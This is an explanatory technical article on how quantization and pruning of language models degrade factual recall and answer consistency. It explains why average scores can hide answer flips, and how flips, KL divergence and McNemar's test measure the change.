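# How compression damages factual accuracy and conversational consistency in language models, and how the damage is measured

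## What does compression do to a language model, and when is it naive?

A large language model is a program that predicts text using a very large set of numbers, called weights, learned in training. Compression reduces the space these weights take up. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, while pruning deletes some of them. A compressed model needs less memory and usually generates text faster, and with moderate compression its average test scores stay close to the original's. But those averages are a poor guide to whether the model still gets facts right or stays consistent over a long conversation.

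The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers, called activations, by a matrix of weights, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes learned information as distributed across the weights, so an engineer cannot set the facts aside and compress only the rest.

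A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, while other settings draw one at random according to the probabilities. Removing that randomness helps when comparing a compressed model with its full-precision parent, the uncompressed original.

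Compression shifts all the logits a little. The output stays the same where the top token leads by a wide gap, but where two tokens are nearly tied, the model may produce a different one, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

### Memory and speed

Open models usually come with 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs 16 gigabytes (GB) for its weights alone at 16 bits, 8 GB at 8 bits, 4 GB at 4 bits and 2 GB at 2 bits. Without compression, fewer people could run the largest models. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) compressed OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, to 3 bits per weight, so that it fit on one 80 GB graphics processor instead of the five it needs at 16 bits.

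Memory also limits speed. To write one token, the processor has to read all the weights, and it does very little arithmetic with each. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that a 7-billion-weight Llama model on a desktop graphics card took 10 milliseconds to read a 200-token prompt but 310 milliseconds to write 20 tokens. The processor handles the prompt's tokens together, reading the weights once for all of them, but it has to read the weights again for each new token. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size raises the maximum writing speed about fourfold, and Lin and colleagues measured a little over threefold in practice.

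### Rounding by hand

Round-to-nearest is the simplest form of quantization. Suppose a program uses it to store four weights, 0.12, −0.07, 0.31 and 2.4, as signed 4-bit integers. These integers have sixteen possible values, from −8 to 7, but a symmetric grid uses only −7 to 7. The largest weight maps to 7, so one step of the grid is 2.4/7 ≈ 0.343. The program divides each weight by the step, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores the result. When the model runs, it multiplies the stored number by the step to get an approximate weight back.

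| Weight | Stored, shared step of 0.343 | Recovered | Stored, own step of 0.0443 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.133 |
| −0.07 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.089 |
| 0.31 | 1 | 0.343 | 7 | 0.310 |
| 2.4 | 7 | 2.4 | separate group | separate group |

With the shared step, the first two weights become zero. In the right-hand columns, the first three weights have their own scale at the same bit width. Their largest value is 0.31, so the step shrinks to 0.31/7 = 0.0443, and all three stay nonzero with small errors.

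The 2.4 is an outlier, a value so large that it widens the grid steps for the values around it. Real models also have outliers. *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2024) found that the weights of LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, have a standard deviation of 0.02 and a largest absolute value of 0.54, averaged over the layers. A single symmetric 4-bit scale for such a layer would have a step of 0.077. Every weight with an absolute value below half a step, 0.039, would then round to zero. That would be about 95 percent of the weights if they followed a bell curve.

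Practical methods therefore divide each row of weights into short groups and store a scale for each group, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own group. Groups of 128 weights are common, and Frantar and colleagues report that they add about 0.15 bits per weight. Many formats also store an offset, or zero-point, so that the grid runs from the smallest weight in the group to the largest instead of spreading evenly around zero. For the four example weights, this gives fifteen steps of 0.165 starting at −0.07, so 0.12 becomes 0.095, whereas the symmetric grid rounded it to zero.

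These extra numbers explain why the label on a compressed file understates its size. GGUF is a file format for running models on personal computers, and its levels have names such as Q4_K_M, in which the digit gives the nominal bit width. Q8_0 stores 32 weights at 8 bits each plus one 16-bit scale, which comes to 8.5 bits per weight. The lower levels mix precisions and give some matrices more bits than others. Hugging Face's *quant descriptions* list a nominal 2.625 bits for Q2_K, but a whole Q2_K file of Llama-3.1-8B averages 3.16. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize*, the tool that makes these files, gives the following figures for that model:

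| Level | Bits per weight | File size (GiB, 1.07 GB each) | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (parent) | 16.00 | 14.96 | 29 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 | 51 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.14 | 59 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.33 | 67 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 | 72 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.41 | 70 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 | 80 |

Quantizing to Q4_K_M gives most of the speedup. Quantizing further saves more memory but little more time, so the main reason to use a Q2_K model is that nothing larger fits in memory.

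### What GPTQ and AWQ add

Round-to-nearest treats each weight alone. GPTQ, the method of Frantar and colleagues, instead tries to preserve what each layer puts out. It runs sample text, the calibration text, through the model and records the inputs $X$ that reach a layer with weights $W$. It then looks for quantized weights $\widehat{W}$ that minimise

$$\lVert WX - \widehat{W}X \rVert^2,$$

the squared difference between the old outputs and the new. The procedure goes through the matrix column by column. It rounds one column, works out the error this causes, and adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded so that they cancel as much of the error as they can. The size of each adjustment depends on how the inputs vary together in the calibration text.

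Suppose two weights, 0.34 and 0.23, always receive the same input, and the grid has steps of 0.1. Only their sum, 0.57, affects the output. Round-to-nearest gives 0.3 and 0.2, which is 0.07 short. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3, adds the missing 0.04 to the second to get 0.27, and rounds that to 0.3. The total is 0.6, so the error is only 0.03, although the second weight ends up further from its original value than it would with round-to-nearest.

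GPTQ greatly outperformed round-to-nearest on the models of 2022. Frantar and colleagues compared them by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts running text better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OPT-175B scored 8.34 at 16 bits. At 4 bits, round-to-nearest raised this to 10.54 and GPTQ to only 8.37. At 3 bits, round-to-nearest raised it to about 7,300 and GPTQ to 8.68. The comparison used one scale for each row of weights, which puts round-to-nearest at a disadvantage. With a separate scale for each group of 128 weights, the two methods are much closer. For Llama-2-7B, which scores 5.47 before compression, Lin and colleagues report 5.73 for round-to-nearest at 4 bits and 5.69 for GPTQ.

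AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) is based on the observation that a few weights matter far more than the rest. Lin and colleagues quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits in groups of 128, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then tried keeping 1 percent of the weight channels at 16 bits, where a channel is all the weights that receive one particular input. Perplexity was still 22.37 when they chose the channels with the largest weights, but fell to 11.39 when they chose those with the largest activations. When an input is large, even a small weight contributes a lot to the sum, and the weight's rounding error is multiplied by that input too.

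Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit channels in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ gets much the same protection by scaling. It multiplies an important channel's weights by a factor $s$ before rounding and divides the matching input by $s$. Without rounding, the two changes would cancel exactly. The grid step usually stays the same, because another weight in the group sets the maximum, so the division shrinks the channel's rounding error by a factor of about $s$. In the example above, doubling 0.12 gives 0.24, which rounds up to 0.343. Halving the input then makes the effective weight 0.171, which is still imprecise but closer to 0.12 than the earlier result of zero.

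Too large a factor makes the rounding of ordinary weights less accurate. On OPT-6.7B, perplexity rose from 11.92 with a factor of 2 to 12.36 with a factor of 4, because about a fifth of the groups then had a different, generally coarser step. AWQ therefore tries a range of factors for each layer and keeps the set that changes the layer's output least. On Llama-2-7B at 4 bits, it reached a perplexity of 5.60.

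Both methods depend on the calibration text, GPTQ more than AWQ. Frantar and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on 128 passages of general web text. Lin and colleagues calibrated a 3-bit OPT-6.7B on medical abstracts and evaluated it on company emails, then did the reverse. Compared with matched text, the mismatch raised perplexity by 2.3 to 4.9 points for GPTQ and 0.5 to 0.6 for AWQ. AWQ takes only the average size of each input from the sample, so it is less prone to overfitting. Neither method checks whether the model can still recall facts outside the sample.

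### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and sparsity is the share of weights it removes. The oldest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. On large language models, it fails at low sparsity. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, found that magnitude pruning preserved OPT-175B's accuracy only up to 10 percent sparsity, and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30 percent.

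The reason is the one that motivates AWQ. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, point to a few activations in large models that are about 100 times the typical size. Take a weight of 0.1 on an input of 100 and a weight of 0.5 on an input of 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.1, which contributes 10 to the output, and keeps the 0.5, which contributes 0.5. Their method, Wanda, scores each weight by its absolute value times the overall size of its input in the calibration text:

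$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2 .$$

It ranks the weights that feed each output separately and removes the lowest-scoring ones. The surviving weights keep their values.

SparseGPT, the method of Frantar and Alistarh, also repairs the survivors. Its objective resembles that of GPTQ, with a mask $M$ of ones and zeros that marks which weights stay:

$$\min_{M,\,\widehat{W}} \lVert WX - (M \odot \widehat{W})X \rVert^2 ,$$

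where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Finding the best mask and the best weights together is computationally out of reach for large layers. SparseGPT approximates: it moves through the matrix in blocks of columns, removes the weights whose loss the remaining ones can best make up for, and adjusts the weights still ahead of it to compensate.

Zeros save more computation when they fall in a regular pattern that the hardware supports. Scattered zeros save little by themselves because a computer has to record where they are, and *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) notes that the usual formats for sparse matrices work poorly at moderate sparsity. The 2:4 pattern removes two of every four consecutive weights. The file then holds the two remaining weights and a short index of their positions, and NVIDIA's processors can skip the zeros. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*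 (2021) reports nearly double speed on large matrix multiplications. However, the pattern limits which weights can be kept, so if three weights in a group of four are important, one of them still has to be removed.

Sun and colleagues compared the three methods by average accuracy, in percent, over seven standard tests, with no retraining:

| Method | Llama-2-7B, 50% anywhere | Llama-2-7B, 2:4 | Llama-2-70B, 50% anywhere | Llama-2-70B, 2:4 |
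|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned parent | 59.7 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| Magnitude | 51.1 | 45.6 | 60.9 | 60.0 |
| Wanda | 56.2 | 48.8 | 67.0 | 64.1 |
| SparseGPT | 56.2 | 50.9 | 67.3 | 63.9 |

Removing half the weights of the 70-billion-weight model barely changes its average score. The 7-billion-weight model loses about 9 points under 2:4 pruning even with the better method, and because random guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests, the real loss is larger than that figure suggests. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or layers, which makes the model physically smaller on any hardware.

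### Distillation and the KV cache

Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate a larger one. The new model may have a different architecture, and it learns from new data with a new objective. Ning and colleagues leave distillation out of their tests because these differences would make it impossible to tell which changes came from the compression. In practice, developers also combine distillation with other compression methods. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish model made by structured pruning followed by distillation.

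The KV cache stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token already in the text, so that the model need not compute them again. The cache grows with the conversation, and Li and colleagues note that for long texts or many simultaneous users it can take up more memory than the weights. Software can quantize the cache separately from the weights. Coarse quantization of the cache damages the model's record of what the user has just said, while in the weights it damages what the model learned in training. A study of long conversations therefore has to state which of the two it compressed.

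### What counts as naive

Papers and manuals use the word "naive" loosely. The llama.cpp documentation applies it to an ordinary Q4_K_M conversion with default settings, and strongly recommends adding an importance matrix, a file computed from sample text that guides the rounding. Elsewhere it often just means round-to-nearest. It is more useful to call compression naive when it is done in one pass after training, with no retraining, and someone accepts the result based on perplexity or average accuracy alone.

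By that definition, GPTQ and AWQ are not crude methods, but people often use them naively. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) note in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* that developers often validate compressed models by these two measures. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, describes GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ files as part of the default route for running models locally, where quality scores are the first screen and direct safety tests come later, if at all. Frantar and colleagues, who developed GPTQ, had already written in 2022 that the effect of compression on secondary measures, particularly bias, deserved thorough study.

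Sometimes the publisher cannot run even the first screening test. In July 2026, GrEarl (2026), in *Kimi-K3 GGUF*, released a version of the very large model Kimi K3 at 2.67 bits per weight, an 865 GiB download, and noted that they did not own enough hardware to run it. Other users provided the test results on the page.

Some models are trained for low precision rather than compressed afterward. In this quantization-aware training, the model works with coarse weights while it learns and can adapt to them. According to the *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* page, that model's official 4-bit release was trained this way.

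### Recall, hallucination and consistency

Factual recall means producing a fact from the weights alone, without a source document. Suppose a user asks where a minor composer was born, and the parent model names the right town but the compressed copy does not. The copy's recall has failed. A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or that the given source does not support. The copy has therefore also hallucinated if it presents a wrong town as fact, whereas an answer of "I don't know" is only a recall failure.

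A model can also hallucinate when it doesn't need to recall any facts. Given the composer's obituary to summarize, it may add a prize that the text doesn't mention.

A model is consistent if its replies agree with one another and with what the user set up at the start, including any persona the model is supposed to keep. A model that names the wrong town in its second reply and sticks to it for twenty more is consistent but inaccurate. If it instead names the right town and later a different one, it has contradicted itself, but a test of single questions might record only the correct answer.

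Recent studies measure these failures separately. Wu and colleagues collect the questions that the parent answers correctly and the compressed copy gets wrong, then measure how confident the copy is in its wrong answers. Ning and colleagues test knowledge with exam questions and questions about real people and fictional characters, truthfulness with a test built around common misconceptions, and persona with role-play dialogues. For most of these they report retention, the copy's score divided by its parent's, so a fall from 60 to 54 is a retention of 0.9. A damaged copy can still have a retention of 1, because new errors on some questions can cancel out new correct answers on others. To detect such damage, researchers count these flips or compare the two models' token probabilities using KL divergence.

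## How can scores stay level while answers change?

An average score shows how many questions a model gets right, but not which ones. Suppose a full-precision parent answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its compressed copy gets 50 of those wrong but correctly answers 45 that the parent got wrong. Accuracy falls only from 70.0 to 69.5 percent, yet 95 answers, or 9.5 percent, have flipped between right and wrong. Someone who relied on one of the 50 lost answers is not helped by a new correct answer to a different question.

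### Measures of quality and measures of change

Let $b$ be the number of answers that go from right to wrong, $c$ the number that go from wrong to right, and $N$ the number of questions. Average accuracy, $A$, is the number of right answers divided by $N$. Then

$$\text{accuracy loss} = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{N}.$$

In the same notation, retention is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{copy}}}{A_{\text{parent}}}.$$

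In the example, retention is 0.695/0.700, or 0.993. On multiple-choice tests, retention overstates how much ability is left because it includes points that guessing would earn. With four options, guessing earns 25 percent. If a score falls from 60 to 54 percent, retention is 0.90, but subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers it to 29/35, or 0.83.

Perplexity is an average over the tokens of a text:

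$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Here too, changes can cancel. Suppose a text has two tokens and the parent gives each a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. A copy that gives them 0.8 and 0.3125 also has a perplexity of 2, because the product of the probabilities is still 0.25. But at the second position the copy may now prefer a different token.

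KL divergence compares the whole distributions. If the parent gives token $v$ the probability $P(v)$ and the copy gives it $Q(v)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

averaged over all positions. The sum is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, so a change at one position cannot cancel a change at another. If the vocabulary in the two-token example had only two entries, the average KL divergence would be 0.15.

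Accuracy and perplexity measure how good a model is, while flips and KL divergence measure how much the compressed model's outputs differ from the original's. The outputs can change without the model getting better or worse overall.

### The study that introduced flips

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) proposed flips and KL divergence as measures for compressed language models. They worked mostly with the chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi, which have 6 to 70 billion weights. They quantized each model in several ways and tested it on ten tasks, including MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. The table gives MMLU results for three of the models, with the change in accuracy in points, then the flip rate in percent. Bitsandbytes is a software library for quantization, and its 8-bit mode rounds the activations as well as the weights.

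| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | +0.08 / 0.60 | −0.01 / 0.26 | +0.03 / 1.05 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 / 4.15 | −0.55 / 3.32 | +0.05 / 2.51 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.62 / 7.50 | −0.76 / 4.05 | −0.68 / 4.47 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.58 / 8.26 | −0.45 / 4.26 | −1.71 / 7.05 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 / 10.65 | −0.78 / 5.65 | −1.57 / 7.44 |

*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) cites this study for flip rates of 5 to 13.6 percent with an accuracy loss of less than 2 percent. But the 13.6 percent comes from Llama-2-7B under SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method that also rounds activations, and accuracy there fell by 2.36 points. In cases where the chat models lost less than 2 points on a multiple-choice test, the highest flip rate was about 11 percent. The flip rate under 8-bit GPTQ stayed below 1.5 percent throughout. These rates leave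 out answers that change from one wrong option to another, and including them raises the MMLU figures by about 43 percent.

Flips were more common when the model had to write a long answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compressing Cohere's R+ model to 8 bits with bitsandbytes left its score unchanged at 69.5 percent, but 12.4 percent of its answers flipped.

Losses and gains come out nearly equal because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. This largely offsets the fact that a good model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and that a wrong answer can change to another wrong option. When Dutta and colleagues quantized Llama-2-70B to 4 bits with bitsandbytes, 5.0 percent of its right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. The original model was less confident in its wrong answers, where its top option led the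 runner-up by an average of 43 percentage points of probability, compared with 76 for right answers. The published rates imply that about half of the changed wrong answers became correct, and that the model lost the right answer on 3.2 percent of questions and gained it on 2.4 percent.

The study also tested whether models with more flips write worse replies. It used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, with GPT-4 scoring the replies out of ten. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 at full precision and between 6.80 and 7.23 after quantization, with a larger drop in the second turn. Among the larger models, those with more flips on MMLU tended to score lower on MT-Bench. The smaller models showed no consistent pattern, and some scored higher after quantization.

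### Is the copy worse, or only different?

A flip rate alone cannot settle this. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every question on which the two models agree, since those cannot show which model is better. If compression has not changed the underlying accuracy, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so $b$ should behave like the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's statistic is

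$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

In the example of 1,000 questions, the test statistic is 25/95, or 0.26, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5 percent level. A fair coin tossed 95 times gives 50 or more heads about a third of the time. The test therefore gives no evidence that accuracy changed.

This result doesn't show that the score stayed the same. The standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{b+c}/N$, or 0.97 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 2.4. Treating the two scores as independent would double the standard error and hide real losses.

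Some flips would happen without any compression. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software and which other requests the server is handling. Greedy decoding does not remove this effect. Kübler and colleagues measured it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a suite of 25,282 questions:

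| Change from the first run | Accuracy (points) | Flips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, same command again | +0.02 | 1.31 |
| Different processor model | +0.14 | 2.73 |
| Different software | +0.08 | 2.76 |
| 8-bit weights | −0.11 | 4.45 |
| 8-bit floating-point weights and activations | +0.04 | 8.71 |
| 8-bit KV cache and attention | −0.79 | 9.03 |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.63 |

The two 8-bit floating-point runs flipped almost the same share of answers, but only the one with a compressed KV cache lost accuracy. McNemar's test clearly detected the loss. Kübler and colleagues conclude that developers should test for lost accuracy instead of setting a limit on flips. That is sound advice for someone who only wants to know whether a copy is worse on average. A hospital or company that has checked its parent model's answers one by one also needs the flip rate, because it can't assume that the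 copy will give the same answers.

A flip rate needs a baseline from the same model. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) repeated 2,400 decisions on two Cloudflare models that choose among fixed options, without quantizing them further. Restarting the server, changing the software or grouping requests differently altered between 0 and 0.92 percent of decisions. Quantizing to Q8_0 altered about 1 percent, which is hard to distinguish from the noisiest baseline. Q4_K_M altered 5.8 percent in the 9-billion-weight model and 3.5 percent in the 27-billion-weight one, both well above every baseline. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, the bigger model's Q4_K_M copy scored only six questions below its parent, because 436 answers got worse and 430 got better.

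### When perplexity looks fine

A year before the flips study, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues argued in *Compressing LLMs* (2023) that perplexity was a poor guide to lost knowledge. They used their benchmark, LLM-KICK, to test compressed versions of Vicuna, a chat model built on the first LLaMA. A compressed model counted as matching the original if it lost no more than 5 percent of the original's performance. Perplexity changed little up to 45 to 60 percent sparsity. But on trivia questions answered from memory, every pruning method failed the 5 percent standard by the time sparsity reached 30 to 35 percent. With patterns such as 2:4, the model lost half of its performance or more.

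The results were better when the prompt included documents containing the answer. With these documents, pruned Vicuna-7B matched the unpruned model up to about 40 percent sparsity, and pruned Vicuna-13B did so up to about 50 percent. The pruned models also summarized news articles well, though less so when the articles were long. They could still find a fact in the prompt even after pruning had made them unreliable at recalling it from memory.

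This contrast between reading and recall is the most useful result of LLM-KICK. Its figures for quantization now look less reliable. Jaiswal and colleagues report that 8-bit GPTQ lowered scores on the trivia questions by 8 to 10 percent, which does not fit the tiny flip rates that Dutta and colleagues later found for the same method. Jaiswal and colleagues also tested only one family of models.

Perplexity can also miss other changes in behaviour. When Rath and Maliakkal removed half the weights of Mistral-7B with Wanda, perplexity rose by only 3.5 percent. But on questions where the right answer was that nobody could know, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28 to 52 percent, so a good quality score can't replace a direct test of bias or safety.

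The most extreme case comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ultra Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization via Stable Diagonal Curvature Estimate*. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 3 bits in groups of 64 weights. The accuracy column shows the average over eight multiple-choice tests, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judged the MT-Bench answers. QuaRot rotates the weights to spread out the outliers, then corrects errors much as GPTQ does.

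| Method | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit parent | 7.22 | 67.8 | 7.54 |
| QuaRot | 8.19 | 64.5 | 7.00 |
| GPTQ | 8.33 | 40.4 | 0.98 |
| AWQ | 8.90 | 63.2 | 6.89 |
| Round-to-nearest | 11.02 | 59.7 | 5.68 |

Judged by perplexity, GPTQ did better than AWQ and much better than round-to-nearest. Yet its MT-Bench score was at the bottom of the scale, which Kim and colleagues read as a sign of malformed or repetitive text. (They give the score as 0.98 in their text and 0.97 in their table.)

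Accuracy would have revealed the damage here. Kim and colleagues call an accuracy of 40.4 percent "non-trivial", but random guessing on these eight tests would score about 35 percent, since some have only two or three options. Retention is 0.60 before subtracting the score expected from guessing and about 0.16 after.

Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. With little calibration text, GPTQ's estimates of how the inputs vary together are noisy. The calibration text and the perplexity test both came from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so a copy that had overfitted to this kind of text could still score well on the test. Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because QuaRot used the same text and a similar correction and still scored 7.00. GPTQ also avoided this failure at 3 bits on the two other models they tested on MT-Bench, scoring 6.88 and 6.98.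 The case shows that a model can be unusable despite acceptable perplexity, but not that 3-bit GPTQ usually fails this way.

### Why close decisions flip

Under greedy decoding, let the parent's two highest logits be $z_1$ and $z_2$, so the margin is $m = z_1 - z_2$. Compression adds an error to each, and the new margin is

$$m' = (z_1 + e_1) - (z_2 + e_2) = m + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = e_1 - e_2.$$

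An error that raises both logits equally has no effect. The runner-up overtakes only if $\varepsilon$ is below $-m$. If $\varepsilon$ follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of that is

$$P(\text{change} \mid m) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ this gives:

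| Margin | Top token's probability relative to the runner-up | Chance of a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 16% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.3% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.003% |

The share of answers that change on a whole test is the average of these chances, so it depends on the size of the noise and on how many decisions are close. This explains much of what Dutta and colleagues found. Fewer bits mean more noise and therefore more flips. Hard tests have more close decisions than easy ones, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins than right ones.

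Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the formula on reward models, which give each candidate reply a single score. The margin is the difference between two replies' scores. They quantized eight models to 4 bits, using four methods, and found that 89 to 100 percent of the flips had margins within two standard deviations of the noise. In one model family, the share of comparisons in that range fell from 25 percent at 0.6 billion weights to 7 percent at 8 billion, which helps explain why small models flip more. One reward model's results matched the opening example almost exactly. Out of 2,985 decisions, 60 got worse and 59 got better, and accuracy moved by 0.03 points.

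The formula was less accurate at predicting exact rates. It overestimated the number of flips in all 30 combinations of reward model and method, typically by 20 to 45 percent. For ordinary language models acting as judges, it sometimes underestimated the number. It predicted that a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B would change 23.6 percent of its verdicts, but the model changed 37.6 percent, including many with margins of three to five standard deviations.

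The noise can also be biased toward particular answers. If compression favours the runner-up by 0.3 on average, a margin of 0.2 flips 58 percent of the time instead of 34. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports such a bias in a 0.6-billion-weight model answering multiple-choice questions. At 4 bits, the model's skew toward particular answer positions was 0.53, while the loss of accuracy alone would predict 0.06. Compression can also shrink all the margins, so that the same amount of noise flips more answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite work by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) in which such shrinkage predicted the flip rates of 16 models with a median error of one point. On reward models, though, Shewale and colleagues found that adding shrinkage to the formula improved its predictions in only 17 of 30 cases.

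The formula also describes a single decision, whereas a written answer contains hundreds. If each token had a 0.1 percent chance of changing, a 500-token answer would have a 39 percent chance of departing from the parent's somewhere. Often only the wording changes. But if the new token begins a wrong calculation, the model continues from its own mistake, and the parent's margins no longer help predict what comes next. *Exact on Paper* (2026), which changed only the serving software, found in an exploratory analysis that output length predicted flips in written answers just as well as the margin did. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* that the margin account also fits some results from agents that use tools. The account does not describe a collapse like that of 3-bit GPTQ, where the errors are too large to treat as a small disturbance.

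### Three traps in scoring

A model can give a correct answer and get no credit because the scoring program can't read it. If the program expects the letter B and the model writes "Vienna", the program may record a wrong answer. Kübler and colleagues dropped a mathematics test for Llama-3.3-70B because a parsing mismatch put even the parent model's score near zero. In the same study, the score of a 4-bit copy of that model fell from 57 to 18 percent. A spot check in different software showed a much smaller drop, which pointed to a bug in the first program. Format failures can also make damage look smaller. Rath and Maliakkal found that the average share of newly biased answers from Mistral-7B fell from 46 to 40 percent as sparsity rose from 50 to 70 percent. They attribute the apparent improvement to replies that their software could no longer parse. Researchers can avoid much of this scoring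 error by counting unreadable replies separately and reading a sample of them.

Multiple-choice tests can hide lost knowledge because choosing an answer is easier than producing one. The correct option is already in the prompt, so a model that only weakly retains the fact may still pick it out. Jaiswal and colleagues give this as the reason their pruned models lost accuracy less abruptly on MMLU than on trivia questions with no options. Multiple-choice tests also usually require only one token or a comparison of fixed options, so errors cannot build up over a long reply. A test of factual recall should therefore make the model write the answer.

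Language-model judges can mark free text, but they introduce errors. GPT-4 gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 a score of 6.52 at full precision and 6.86 after 8-bit SmoothQuant, and Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in the judging. Scores from different judges, such as the GPT-4 scores from 2024 and those Kim and colleagues obtained from a Llama judge, are not comparable. A judge without a reference answer may also miss a fluently worded mistake about an obscure subject. Quantizing the judge adds further error. Shewale and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding changed 6.4 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts while its accuracy rose by 0.07 points. Researchers should use the same full-precision judge for the original model and its compressed copy.

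### Were the lost answers only guesses?

If a parent model rates two options about equally and happens to pick the right one, a compressed copy that picks the other has not lost any knowledge, and its expected score on such questions is the same. Shewale and colleagues accept this argument, and one of their experiments supports it. They had a reward model choose the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, before and after the model was quantized to 4 bits. The two versions chose different solutions for half of the problems, but the final answer differed in only 4.5 percent.

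*Bits or permutations?* offers a way to check how much change the lost accuracy would explain by itself. For four-option questions, it replaces a share $r$ of the parent's answers with random guesses, where

$$r = \frac{A_{\text{parent}} - A_{\text{copy}}}{A_{\text{parent}} - 0.25}.$$

If accuracy falls from 65 to 61 percent, $r$ is 0.1. The diluted parent then has the same accuracy as the copy, so any other difference between them needs another explanation. The quantized copies of the two small models tested changed their answers when the options were reordered, but no more often than the diluted parents did.

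Results from Kübler and colleagues suggest, as a rough estimate, that most flips affect answers that were already unsteady in the parent model. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On a little under half of the questions, the result was the same every time. When they compared a 4-bit copy with the parent, they counted 2,472 flips, of which only 356, or 14 percent, were on the questions with steady results.

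But a parent that gets a question right in nine runs out of ten is probably not guessing, and with greedy decoding its users may see the right answer every time. The argument also assumes that gains and losses balance, and whether they do depends on the questions. Shewale and colleagues gave reward models a correct solution to a problem alongside three persuasive wrong ones. Among the Skywork models with fewer than 8 billion weights, 4-bit round-to-nearest made 146 choices worse and 54 better. In a second family of models, a different 4-bit format made 13 choices worse and 41 better.

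The guessing argument is a good reason not to treat a 9.5 percent flip rate as a 9.5 percent loss of knowledge. The 356 flips on steady questions are harder to attribute to guessing, though some are gains and a few may be rounding noise. A stricter test of lost knowledge would count only questions that the parent answers correctly in every run and under several wordings, and that the copy repeatedly gets wrong.

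## How much stored knowledge does low precision destroy?

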